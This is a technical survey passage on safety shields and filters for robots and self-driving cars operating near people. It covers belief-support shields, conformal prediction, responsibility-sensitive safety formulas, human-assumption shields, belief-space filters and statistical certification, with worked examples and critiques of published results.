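Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, base their shield on the *belief support*, which is the set of all states that have a nonzero probability under the robot's current belief. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the robot observes next, it can still, with probability one, reach its goal and avoid every unsafe state. In their example, a robot on a grid knows that it is in the second or third cell of a row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. Moving east takes it one cell, or two if it slips. If it is in the third cell and slips, it hits the obstacle, so the shield blocks the move, however unlikely it is that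 the robot is in the third cell.

Working with sets makes the computation much easier, since there are infinitely many possible beliefs but only finitely many belief supports. Even so, three of the nine test models were too large to process whole within an hour, so Sheng and colleagues divided them into parts, such as the rooms of a building. Without a shield, their planner entered unsafe states in every test model, up to 192 times per run on average. With a shield, it never did. The hidden facts were the robot's own position, its battery level, and whether a rock was valuable or dangerous. The rock's quality is the closest of these to a person's intention, because it stays the same while the robot gathers evidence about it.

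A person's intention would probably be harder to deal with, because people rarely do anything that rules an intention out. In the earlier workbench example, each drift of the hand to the left triples the odds that the person wants the tray rather than the coffee cup. After ten drifts, a robot that began with even odds gives the tray a probability of 99.998%. But the cup is still possible, so it stays in the belief support, and the shield guards against it as fully as before. A shield that tolerates no risk therefore gains little from a probability model of intentions unless some observations are conclusive. Filters that use the probabilities in the belief can benefit from inconclusive evidence, but they rely on those probabilities being accurate.

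The planner also approximates the belief with a random sample of states, and Sheng and colleagues warn that the sample may miss an unsafe one. They used 10,000 samples at the start of each run. A sample of that size misses an intention with a probability of one in 100,000 about 90% of the time, and such rare intentions may well matter most for safety.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues used shields of the same kind to protect deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the policy. They prove that such a shield can keep a robot out of unsafe states without using any probabilities. Its designers only have to list every transition that could happen, and the guarantee still holds if the list includes some that can't. This is useful for robots near people, because it is easier to say that somebody might turn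 round than to say how often. The guarantee therefore depends on the list being complete, as it does with a limit on hand speed.

In six simulated tasks, the learning algorithm was safe during training only with the shield, and the shield often helped it learn faster. Telling the algorithm which states were possible, without blocking any actions, helped less and did not make it safe. Carr and colleagues could also phase out the shield after training and keep most of the benefit. They recommend this where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate rather than dangerous, so the recommendation does not cover robots that could hit people.

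An older method does set a threshold on the belief. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), an expert describes how the robot should behave, and the method uses records of the planner's past decisions to turn this description into a precise rule, then blocks actions that break it. In an example that Sheng and colleagues give from this line of work, the expert's rule is that a robot should drive fast only if it is highly confident that an aisle is not cluttered, and the method uses the records to define "highly confident" as a probability of clutter below 7%. The same could be done for a person's intentions, and anyone could read and question the rule. But the 7% is based on what the planner usually did, not on the risk of an accident.

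### Tests on recorded pedestrians

*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents the shield closest to use among people. The shield uses a neural network to predict where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps, rather than representing their intentions, and allows for the network's recent errors.

The method uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound on future ones. For a target failure rate of 5%, it sorts the last 30 prediction errors from smallest to largest and uses one near the top as the radius of a circle around the next predicted position. In the paper's example, the radius is 0.74 grid cells for one step ahead and 1.33 for two. Each time a pedestrian ends up outside the circle, the method moves its choice up the list 19 times as far as it moves it down after a correct prediction.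 These adjustments balance when one prediction in 20 fails, so the failure rate should settle near 5% even if people start to behave differently. The shield then blocks actions that could bring the robot within half a cell of any circle or leave it unable to avoid the circles later in the three-step horizon.

Sheng and colleagues tested the shield in simulation, with a robot crossing a grid where pedestrians followed real recorded paths. The table shows the share of time the robot kept the required distance of half a cell from everyone, averaged over 100 runs with the largest crowd from each set of recordings.

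| Recordings | Pedestrians | No shield | Shield without error circles | Shield with error circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| GC | 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

Only the shield with error circles met the 95% target in all three cases. In the densest crowd, it also lengthened the average journey from 40 to 74 seconds.

However, the target is an average over time, so a robot can meet it and still come too close to somebody on almost every journey, as long as it does so briefly. This is probably what happened in the densest crowd, where the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged a quarter of a cell, half the required distance. People can therefore infer little from the 95% about how likely the robot is to hit them as it passes. The method also assumes that the robot knows exactly where all the pedestrians are,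 which real sensors can't ensure.

None of these seven papers reports a test in which a robot shared a space with a live person. The closest substitutes are the model of walking people that Junges and colleagues used and the recorded paths in this last experiment. Those recordings show people walking among other people, with no robot to avoid. In the simulation, a pedestrian on a collision course keeps going, whereas most real people would step aside.

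## Relying on the person to act to avoid an accident

People usually brake or step aside when they see an accident coming, and designers can build a shield that relies on them to do at least a minimum of this. Such a shield allows actions that would cause a collision if the person did nothing, as long as ordinary care by the person would prevent it. This gives the robot more freedom, but safety then depends partly on the person. The main examples concern vehicles, which take much longer to stop than a robot arm.

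### Reasonable care as a formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start with a car in the middle of a busy highway. Nothing the car does can rule out a crash, because a neighbour could swerve into it at any moment. The only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park. The three researchers, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, therefore set out to guarantee that a self-driving car never *causes* an accident. They based their model, *responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), on the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. It formalises five rules:

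- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they calculate a safe distance. Suppose the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed w. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The safe distance is

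d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. The subtracted term is the front car's stopping distance, and the rest is the distance the rear car covers before it stops. If both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 metres per second squared, b at 5 and B at 8, the safe distance is about 29 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping dead, it would need about 54. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

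When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make the *proper response*, which is to brake at b or harder once the reaction time has passed. An induction much like the one for failsafe trajectories shows that the rear car then never hits the front car, provided the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow them. If someone breaks the rules, the others must still take evasive action where they safely can.

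*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm part of this for cars driving one behind the other. Deciding who caused an accident can be harder than preventing one. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that, because of delays, two cars may determine different times at which a situation became dangerous, and therefore reach different results about who failed to respond in time.

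The rules for pedestrians also assume that people will stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of somebody standing in a residential street, where pedestrians have priority. They assume the person takes half a second to react, and accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The person could then move 0.25 metres while reacting and another 0.25 metres while stopping, so a car only has to be able to stop outside a circle with a radius of half a metre around the person.

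For someone running at 10 kilometres per hour, the published distance is roughly 15 metres. If a car enters the runner's path further away than that and the runner fails to stop, the runner is responsible. But the same assumptions seem to give only about 5 metres. At 10 metres, the car would be responsible under the published figure, but the runner would be responsible under the recalculated one.

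### Three assumptions about the person

It is difficult to write rules for everything a robot might do in every situation. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021), Inala, Ma and colleagues instead specify what the *person* will do to avoid an accident, and let a shield work out which robot actions are safe as a result. They call the guarantee *safety modulo fault*. It holds for anyone who meets three assumptions:

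1. The person puts avoiding an accident above everything else. In the mathematics, an accident has a reward of minus infinity, and the person chooses the plan with the best outcome in the worst case they expect from the robot.
2. The person expects that the robot might take its backup action, such as braking gently in a straight line.
3. If no plan seems certain to be safe, the person takes an action from a known set of human backup actions, such as braking while steering slightly to one side.

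The shield does not need to know where the person wants to go or which backup action they would choose. Before each step, it checks whether the state after the robot's proposed action would be *recoverable*:

1. Assume that the robot takes the proposed action and then repeats its backup action.
2. Assume that the person may take any action in the backup set at each step, and compute a region that contains every state that could result.
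3. Allow the proposed action if the region contains no collision and both robot and person are at rest after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, carry out the robot's backup action.

Inala and colleagues prove that a robot with this shield never has an accident with a person who meets the assumptions, whatever its nominal controller proposes. The robot has to start in a safe state, such as when it and the person are both at rest.

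The proof has two cases. If the person has a plan that is safe against everything they expect, they follow it. This plan is safe even if the robot brakes, because the person expects that it might. If the person has no such plan, they take a backup action, which the shield's check already covered. In both cases the robot can still brake safely at the next step, so the same argument applies there. A stopping shield for a robot arm uses the same kind of induction but treats the person as an opponent, whereas this proof relies on the person to help avoid an accident.

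### Who goes first at an intersection

In the version of the paper titled *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, the robot's backup action is to brake without steering, at a rate of 1 in the simulation's units. The person may brake at any rate between 0.5 and 1 and steer by up to 18 degrees to either side.

Suppose a person is driving at speed 4 towards an intersection that the robot wants to cross. If we ignore steering, the person needs a distance of 4²/(2 · 0.5) = 16 to stop when braking at 0.5, and 8 when braking at 1. The shield assumes that the robot will brake right after its next move, which could leave it standing in the intersection. The person must therefore be able to stop before reaching it.

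At a distance of 20, even the gentlest braking in the set is enough to stop the person in time, so the robot may enter the intersection. At a distance of 12, a person who brakes at 0.5 would still be moving at speed 2 when they reached the robot's path, so the shield makes the robot brake and the person goes first. If the shield could not rely on the person to brake at all, a robot with this backup action could not enter while anyone was driving towards the intersection.

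The check assumes that the person brakes from the first step, whereas RSS allows for a reaction time. For example, the robot is allowed to enter at a distance of 18, but a person who starts to brake one unit of time late needs a distance of 20. Designers could add a delay to the model, which would make the robot more cautious.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in a driving simulation with three tasks: merging into a lane, crossing an intersection, and turning left across oncoming traffic. They compared three controllers. The first was an aggressive controller that drove to its goal as fast as possible and ignored people. The second was the same controller with the shield. The third was a hand-built planner that tried to avoid people by assuming they would keep their current speed and direction.

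The simulated people followed a standard model of pedestrians in which imaginary forces push each person towards a goal and away from obstacles. Each result is an average over 100 simulations. The aggressive controller was often unsafe, and the hand-built planner was safer but still had some unsafe runs. The shielded controller was always safe. It took only slightly longer than the aggressive controller and was much faster than the planner.

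This result provides little independent evidence of safety, because the researchers had tuned the backup actions to be as aggressive as possible while keeping the simulated people safe. The tests do show that such a setting exists and that the robot stays fast with it. Even without the tuning, 100 independent runs with no accident would only put the accident rate below about 3%, by the 3/n rule.

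Eighteen real people then controlled the other vehicle with a keyboard. The researchers told them to put safety first but strongly encouraged them to reach their goal before the robot did. The shielded robot was again much faster than the one with the hand-built planner, but this time somewhat less safe.

Inala and colleagues describe this result more favourably than it deserves. In a heading, they write that the method "ensures safety for real humans", and in the short version they call the shield "almost as safe" as the planner. They are more careful in the abstract, where they claim safety only as long as the person takes the appropriate backup actions. If the planner was safer, as "almost" implies, the shield must have had some unsafe runs. The theorem rules these out when its assumptions hold, so unless the software had a fault, some of the 18 people did not behave as assumed.

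Keyboard steering may have contributed to this. People may also have taken more risks than they would on a road, because a collision on a screen hurts nobody. On the other hand, the participants knew they were in an experiment with a robot and were presumably watching it. Inala and colleagues suggest more cautious settings, tuned to data from real drivers. That should help, but the robot would lose some of the speed that made the shield attractive.

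Designers can also change the robot's backup action. In further simulations, a robot on a highway pulled over to the shoulder instead of stopping in its lane. Another robot was not allowed to stop in one zone of the intersection, so its backup action was to drive out of the zone before braking. It took slightly longer to reach its goal than a robot that could stop anywhere, but it never blocked the intersection. Both robots were always safe with simulated people.

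### Who bears the risk

Inala and colleagues assume that drivers always act to avoid accidents, but acknowledge that real accidents contradict this. They expect the assumption to fail when one driver does not see the other. A distracted person may also brake too late, and a small child may not know that a robot can be dangerous. The guarantee does not cover these people, who are among those most likely to need it.

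RSS has the same weakness. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly run into the road, and their examples of hidden pedestrians include a child. A car with a green light may also drive at normal speed past somebody waiting at a crossing. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, but the person still gets hurt. These rules match how many people drive, and a car that slowed to walking pace beside every pavement would be of little use.

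In *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, Inala and colleagues write that the human "would be at fault for any resulting accident" if the robot acts safely under the assumptions. Their proof shows only that, if there is an accident, the person did not behave as assumed. Someone who failed to brake because they never saw the robot may have done nothing wrong. Designers who rely on the proof therefore need evidence that people near the robot will brake as assumed. So far, Inala and colleagues have chosen the backup actions based on traffic rules, common sense and intuitions about human behaviour.

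A shield could rely less on people who are less able to protect themselves. It could assume that an adult driver will brake but guard against every movement of a child, if its sensors can tell the two apart. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) instead describes a planner that gives less weight to risks borne by road users who are responsible for them. Because motor vehicles bring most of the danger into traffic, the planner also assigns them a small share of responsibility even when they behave well, and this share increases with their weight.

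How much care people should have to take around robots is partly a political question. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and notes that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. People who buy or operate robots benefit from a permissive line, while a pedestrian who never agreed to share the street with one carries some of the risk. This is a good reason for regulators rather than manufacturers to set the parameters, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose. At a workbench, there is less reason to rely on the person, because an arm that can stop in a fraction of a second gains less from it.

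### Learning how drivers share the work

Another way to justify the assumptions is to learn them from what people do. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from a control barrier function, which limits how fast the gap between two vehicles may shrink. The paper divides this limit between the vehicles and adjusts each one's part by a number γ. A vehicle with a positive γ has to do more than an equal share, and the values for all vehicles must add up to at least zero.

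For example, if two slow robots can change speed instantly, h is 0.5 metres and α is 2 per second, the gap between them may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. With an even split, each may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. If γ is 0.2 for one and −0.2 for the other, their limits are 0.3 and 0.7 metres per second. These limits guarantee safety only if both robots keep to them. If one robot had to allow for the other rushing at it at 1.6 metres per second, it would have to retreat at 0.6 metres per second or more.

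Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate γ from recordings of traffic in Boston. The network learned to assign more responsibility for avoiding a collision to a following car than to the car in front. They then used the result as a safety filter in 120 simulated scenarios, with a controller they had deliberately made too fast.

| | Worst case assumed | Even split | Learned split |
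|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.83% | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The learned split was as safe as the worst-case assumption and let the car travel about 6% further, but the safety figures correspond to one, three and one of the 120 scenarios, far too few to rank the methods. The recordings of human drivers may be more informative. The drivers broke the worst-case limit in 44% of the validation data and the learned split's limit in 9.5%, so they evidently rely on each other considerably.

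Recordings do not fully show how much each driver does to avoid a collision, because a driver who slows down may simply have wanted to go slower. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) therefore defines responsibility as someone's willingness to deviate from what they want to do in order to avoid a collision. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) builds on this work with probabilistic allocations.

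Cosner and colleagues also used their model to analyse two crashes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of another car, which kept accelerating. They assigned most of the blame to the car already on the road, but described such judgements as subjective. They treated every road user as a vehicle, so their learned shares provide no evidence about how much care a robot can expect from people on foot.

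## Using what the robot learns about the person during the encounter

Most of the shields described so far rely on assumptions about people that designers fix in advance. But a robot can learn a lot about someone by watching them for a few seconds. From a distance, a car may be unable to tell whether a person crossing the road is walking or riding a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that can go much faster. After tracking their movement for a while, it may be almost certain. If its shield still guards against a fast rider when the person is plainly on foot, the car will brake unnecessarily.

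Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deception Game* that a safety analysis should account for what the robot will learn. They criticise existing methods for treating the robot's present knowledge as permanent. This makes a robot too cautious if it is still unsure about the person. It can also be dangerous, because a robot that currently believes a driver will stay in their lane may act as if the driver could never leave it.

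*Safety with Agency* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use what the robot learns about the person. In filter-aware planning, the shield stays as strict as before, and the planner predicts when the shield will intervene. In the other approach, the shield itself relaxes as the robot becomes more certain about the person. Somebody may then get hurt if the robot's belief is wrong, whereas in filter-aware planning a wrong belief only wastes time or reduces comfort.

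### The worst-case game

Both approaches start from the game between the robot and a person who always makes the most harmful move. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance to the person minus the required clearance, so that a negative margin means failure. The value of the state is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_a V(f(x, u, a)) },

where u stands for the robot's possible actions, a for the person's, and f(x, u, a) is the next state. The value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the robot can secure against the person's most harmful response.

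Suppose a car has a margin of 2 metres and can either brake or continue. If it brakes, the person's most harmful response leads to a state with a value of 0.5. If it continues, the most harmful response leads to a value of −0.3. The present state's value is the smaller of the current margin, 2, and the best value the car can guarantee, 0.5, so it is 0.5. If both options led to negative values, the present state would be unsafe even though the person is still 2 metres outside the required clearance.

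The states with a value of zero or more form the largest possible safe set. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with V = g and recalculates the values until they stop changing. This is the same backward search as in the toy workbench example, except that it computes a margin for each state instead of just labelling it safe or unsafe.

The inner minimum is taken over the person's possible actions. If the designers can justify removing some of those actions, the values and the safe set will either increase or stay the same. Most of the argument about learning during an encounter is about when a robot may remove actions.

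### How far to trust a prediction

An early approach was to have the robot assess its own predictions. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) used the *noisily rational* model of human behaviour, in which people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals. An action's probability is proportional to e^(β·Q), as in the model of people walking along a pavement. Q measures how well the action serves the person's goal, and β is one divided by the temperature, so a higher β makes the modelled person more predictable.

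Fisac and colleagues treat β, which psychologists and economists read as a measure of how rational somebody is, as the robot's confidence in its model. Somebody who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but if the robot's model does not include the spill, its predictions will be wrong and the robot should lower its confidence in them.

The robot estimates β with Bayes' rule. Suppose a person can walk straight towards their presumed goal, veer to the side or turn away, and these actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At β = 2 their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%, and at β = 0.1 they are 37%, 33% and 30%. If the robot initially considers both values of β equally likely and then sees the person turn away, it gives β = 0.1 a probability of 95%. It now predicts that the person could go almost anywhere, and keeps its distance. The person then has to walk straight for four steps before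 β = 2 becomes more likely than β = 0.1.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same room. The drone accepted a flight path only if the estimated probability of a collision was below 1%. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, adjusting its confidence made little difference. When they walked around a spill that the drone could not see, the drone that adjusted its confidence kept further from them than drones with a fixed high or low confidence, and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that the drone did not know about, the adjusting drone kept about the same distance as the others and was several seconds faster.

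The 1% limit applies to the highest probability of a collision at any single moment of the flight, so it does not keep the total risk below 1%. If the risk is 0.8% at each of five moments, the path passes, although the total risk could be as high as 4%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. The people in the recordings also could not react to the drone.

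In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a faster version of the method with live people. They represent a person's possible futures with 8,192 random samples, which a graphics processor can update 125 times per second. A wheeled robot patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room at up to 1.1 metres per second while up to five people walked around in it.

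Lu and colleagues attribute some near misses to errors in tracking people and in the model of how they move. They also observed that people often changed their behaviour in response to the robot, which the model does not include. At first, the robot was too cautious because the predictions for several people filled most of the free space. The researchers solved this by removing fast movements from the predictions for anyone who was standing still. This made the robot more useful but less prepared for someone who suddenly starts moving.

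### Keeping the shield and planning around it

Neither of these robots had a shield that guarded against every movement the person could make, so an unlikely movement could still cause a collision. SHARP (shielding-aware robust planning), the planner by Hu and colleagues, keeps the worst-case shield and uses beliefs about the person only to choose a better route.

The motivating example is a self-driving car trying to overtake a distracted driver on a highway. The shield prevents a collision even if the driver suddenly changes lanes, but its manoeuvres are abrupt. A planner that does not account for the shield will keep proposing actions that the shield overrides. SHARP instead minimises the expected cost of the journey, calculated from the actions the car would take after the shield has checked them.

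Suppose overtaking now saves the car 3 seconds if the driver stays in their lane, but delays it by 10 seconds if they drift across and the shield makes the car brake. If the probability of drifting is 10%, overtaking saves 0.9 · 3 − 0.1 · 10 = 1.7 seconds on average. If the probability is 30%, overtaking delays the car by 0.9 seconds on average, so the car should wait. The shield prevents a collision in both cases, and the car uses its belief about the driver only to decide whether overtaking is worth trying.

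SHARP's belief covers both the driver's preferred lane and the value of β. After each observation, the car applies Bayes' rule and then allows for the possibility that the driver has changed their mind, which keeps it from becoming too certain. At the workbench, ten drifts of the hand to the left raised the belief in the tray to 99.998%. If the robot allows a 2% chance at each step that the person switches between the tray and the cup, the belief levels off at about 97%.

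The planner also predicts how its belief will change. It might stay behind the driver for two seconds because it predicts that the driver's actions will show by then which lane they prefer. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of human actions, so SHARP builds a tree of up to 70 possible future situations. It favours branches that lead to clearly different outcomes, so that the tree includes unlikely actions that would trigger the shield. Solving the resulting problem took 60 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

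Hu and colleagues tested SHARP in simulation on the highway and at an intersection, each with 50 recorded drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. On average, it performed at least 16% better than a state-of-the-art planner that had the same shield and the same method of inferring intentions. That planner penalized getting too close to the other vehicle but did not account for the shield's interventions. On the highway, SHARP also triggered the shield less often.

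The 16% refers to a cost function the researchers chose, so it does not translate directly into minutes saved. The recorded drivers also could not react to the simulated car. Hu and colleagues partly addressed this with 50 further runs in which a simulated driver adjusted their speed to the traffic and changed lanes at random. SHARP still did better. The researchers assume that the car knows exactly where the other vehicle is and what its driver has done so far, which real sensors cannot guarantee.

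If SHARP misjudges the driver, it may wait unnecessarily or trigger the shield more often, but the shield works as before. A follow-up paper, *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), explains that the shield depends only on the unsafe states and on the actions available to the robot and the person, not on the model that predicts what the person will do. In that paper, the robot also chooses actions partly for what they reveal about the person. Because wrong predictions don't weaken the shield, filter-aware planning is attractive wherever a worst-case shield leaves the robot enough freedom to do its task. Where it doesn't, better planning has limited benefit, because the planner cannot do anything that the shield forbids.

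### Letting beliefs narrow what the shield guards against

*Deception Game*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, introduced *belief-space filters*, which give the robot more freedom by ruling out human actions that seem implausible for this particular person. In their main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The researchers assume that a pedestrian's velocity along one axis is between −2 and 2 metres per second and a Segway rider's is between −8 and 0.

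While the car cannot tell whether the person is a pedestrian or a rider, it guards against both, so the range of velocities it allows for is −8 to 2 metres per second. Once the probability it assigns to a rider falls below a threshold of 0.2, it guards only against a pedestrian, and the range shrinks to −2 to 2. Over 1.5 seconds, the person could cover 12 metres in the negative direction under the wide range, but only 3 metres under the narrow one. The car may then be able to pass in front of someone it would otherwise have had to stop for.

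The filter rules possibilities out only temporarily. If the belief in the rider rises above 0.2 again, the range widens immediately. POMDP shields that use belief supports are stricter because they guard against every possibility with a nonzero probability. A belief-space filter with a threshold of zero does the same.

To prepare for such changes, the filter includes the belief in the game. Its state z consists of the physical state x and the belief b, and the equation becomes

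V(z) = min{ g(x), max_u min_{a ∈ A(z)} V(F(z, u, a)) },

where A(z) contains the actions of every type of person whose probability is at or above the threshold. F gives the next positions and also the next belief. Each move by the person therefore has two effects, since it changes where they are and what the robot will believe about them. The filter can count on noticing a rider who starts to speed up, provided this happens early enough for the car to respond.

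The person in this game may also be deceptive. In one simulated trial, they alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider for more than four seconds, which kept the car's estimate uncertain. The car then turned left, and the person responded by moving in the positive direction, which no rider in the model can do. This revealed that they were on foot, so the car turned right and passed in front of them. The filter found this manoeuvre by itself, because the car could no longer get past safely without learning whether the person was walking or riding. A real pedestrian might be alarmed by a car that swerves to test their reaction.

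### When the belief is wrong

The guarantee of a belief-space filter depends on what Hu, Zhang and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, which is that the person's next action always fits at least one type to which the robot gives a probability at or above the threshold. Under this hypothesis, a deceptive person may keep the robot uncertain about their type, but cannot act like a rider once the robot has stopped guarding against riders.

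Real people can easily break this rule. In the simulation, the car compares the person's speed with the middle of each type's range, which is 0 for a pedestrian and −4 for a rider. If the car treats deviations from the middle as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, each observation of a rider moving at −1 metre per second multiplies the odds in favour of a pedestrian by e, or about 2.7. Starting from even odds, the probability the car gives to a rider falls to 27% after one observation and 12% after two. The shield then guards only against speeds of −2 to 2.

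If the rider then speeds away at −8 metres per second, the next observation, a tenth of a second later, corrects the car's mistake by raising its belief that the person is a rider to 98%. By then the rider has moved 0.8 metres in a direction where the shield had allowed for 0.2. Whether the car can still avoid them depends on how much room it has left. The rider may have had no intent to deceive and may just have been keeping pace with a friend on foot. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would not help much, because one more observation of slow movement takes the belief below it.

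Hu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such violations. They simplified the crossing to five variables, which let them solve the game accurately on a grid. They ran 1,000 simulated encounters for each of four policies, first with a person who kept to the inference hypothesis and then with one who sometimes took actions typical of a type with a probability as low as 5%. The times in the table are for the person who kept to the hypothesis.

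| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Ignore types below the threshold, without predicting how the belief will change | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Belief-space filter | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
| Guard against all types | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

The belief-space filter was as safe as the worst-case policy and about 25% faster when the hypothesis held, but it was hardly safer than the policy that ignores unlikely types when the hypothesis failed. A failure rate of 3.3% would be unacceptable around people, so the case for belief-space filters depends on how reliably a robot can infer what it needs to know.

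The full version of the crossing has 18 variables: five for the car, two for the person's position, and eleven for the probabilities of the two types and nine possible destinations. A grid over that many variables is far too large to compute, so the researchers trained neural networks to play both sides of the game. They again ran 1,000 encounters for each combination. In the table, a failure is a collision or a car leaving the road, and "not finished" includes both failures and runs that took more than ten seconds.

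| Simulated person | Belief-space: failed | Belief-space: not finished | Worst-case: failed | Worst-case: not finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary who keeps to the hypothesis | 5.7% | 5.9% | 22.3% | 84.6% |
| Same adversary, free to break it | 36.4% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 84.4% |
| Adversary trained without beliefs | 1% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 81.2% |
| Noisily rational person | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.2% | 54.5% |

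The belief-space filter failed less often than the worst-case shield in three of the four rows. But an exact worst-case shield would never fail from a safe starting state, so the failures in the right-hand column mainly show that the neural network had learned the harder game badly. Against an adversary who could break the hypothesis, even this badly trained policy failed less than a quarter as often as the belief-space filter, although it rarely got past the person. The last row is the most encouraging for ordinary use, since most people do not deliberately try to mislead a car.

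The method also works with learned predictors. In one intersection scenario from the Waymo data, Hu and colleagues combined the method with a neural network that predicts 64 possible trajectories for another vehicle. The car crossed safely and more smoothly than one that guarded against every possible action. This shows that the method can handle 200 variables, but a single scenario is little evidence of safety.

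### How many trials certify a filter

Once neural networks replace the exact solution, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, because the networks make errors. Engineers can instead test the finished filter in simulation and derive a statistical guarantee. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, provide the method. They draw N random starting states from the learned safe set, simulate what happens from each and count the k failures. They can then certify that the failure rate is at most ε if

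Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ η,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N, and η is the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε.

With no failures, this reduces to (1 − ε)^N ≤ η, the calculation behind the 3/n rule. To certify a risk of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence, the tester needs

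0.99^N ≤ 0.001, so N ≥ ln(0.001)/ln(0.99) ≈ 687.3,

which means 688 trials. A single failure raises the number to 920.

Testers can run millions of simulated trials without hurting anyone, but if the filter fails in 0.5% of encounters, running more trials will only give a more precise estimate of that rate.

Testers can also raise the certified safety level by shrinking the safe set, since states with a high value are further from danger. They require V ≥ δ instead of V ≥ 0 and raise δ until the set contains few enough failures. A small gain in certified safety can require a much smaller set. In Lin and Bansal's example with three vehicles that have to avoid each other, a set with 99.999% certified safety had a volume of 0.56, while one with 99.974% had a volume of 0.81, about 45% larger.

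### Certifying only where the inference is reliable

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) applied this test to the belief-space filter for the 18-variable crossing. The opponent was a neural network trained to cause failures. With δ at 0.1, the filter failed in 438 of 20,000 simulated encounters, so the test certified a safety level of 97.34% with 99.999% confidence.

Most of these failures occurred because the person did something outside the range that the car had inferred. This happened in 475 encounters, of which 338 (71%) ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 encounters, only 100 (about 0.5%) ended in failure. The ordinary method cannot make use of this difference because its only control is δ, and raising δ shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where the car's inference works well. Even with δ at 0.7, the certified level was only 98.7%.

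Hu therefore adds a second condition: a classifier, trained on a million simulated starting states, must predict that the car's inference will hold throughout the encounter. Hu tests and uses the filter only in the *trusted inference region*, where the value is at least δ and the classifier makes this prediction. The proof and the number of trials stay the same, because the only change to the test is that it samples from a smaller region.

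With δ at 0.1, the failures in 20,000 encounters fell from 438 to 107, and the certified level rose to 99.21%. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states, while the ordinary method had to reject many more to reach the same level of safety. Of the remaining 107 failures, 101 involved wrong inference. Failures with correct inference fell from 100 to 6, so the situations where the car's inference about the person is unreliable seem to be largely those where the filter is also unreliable.

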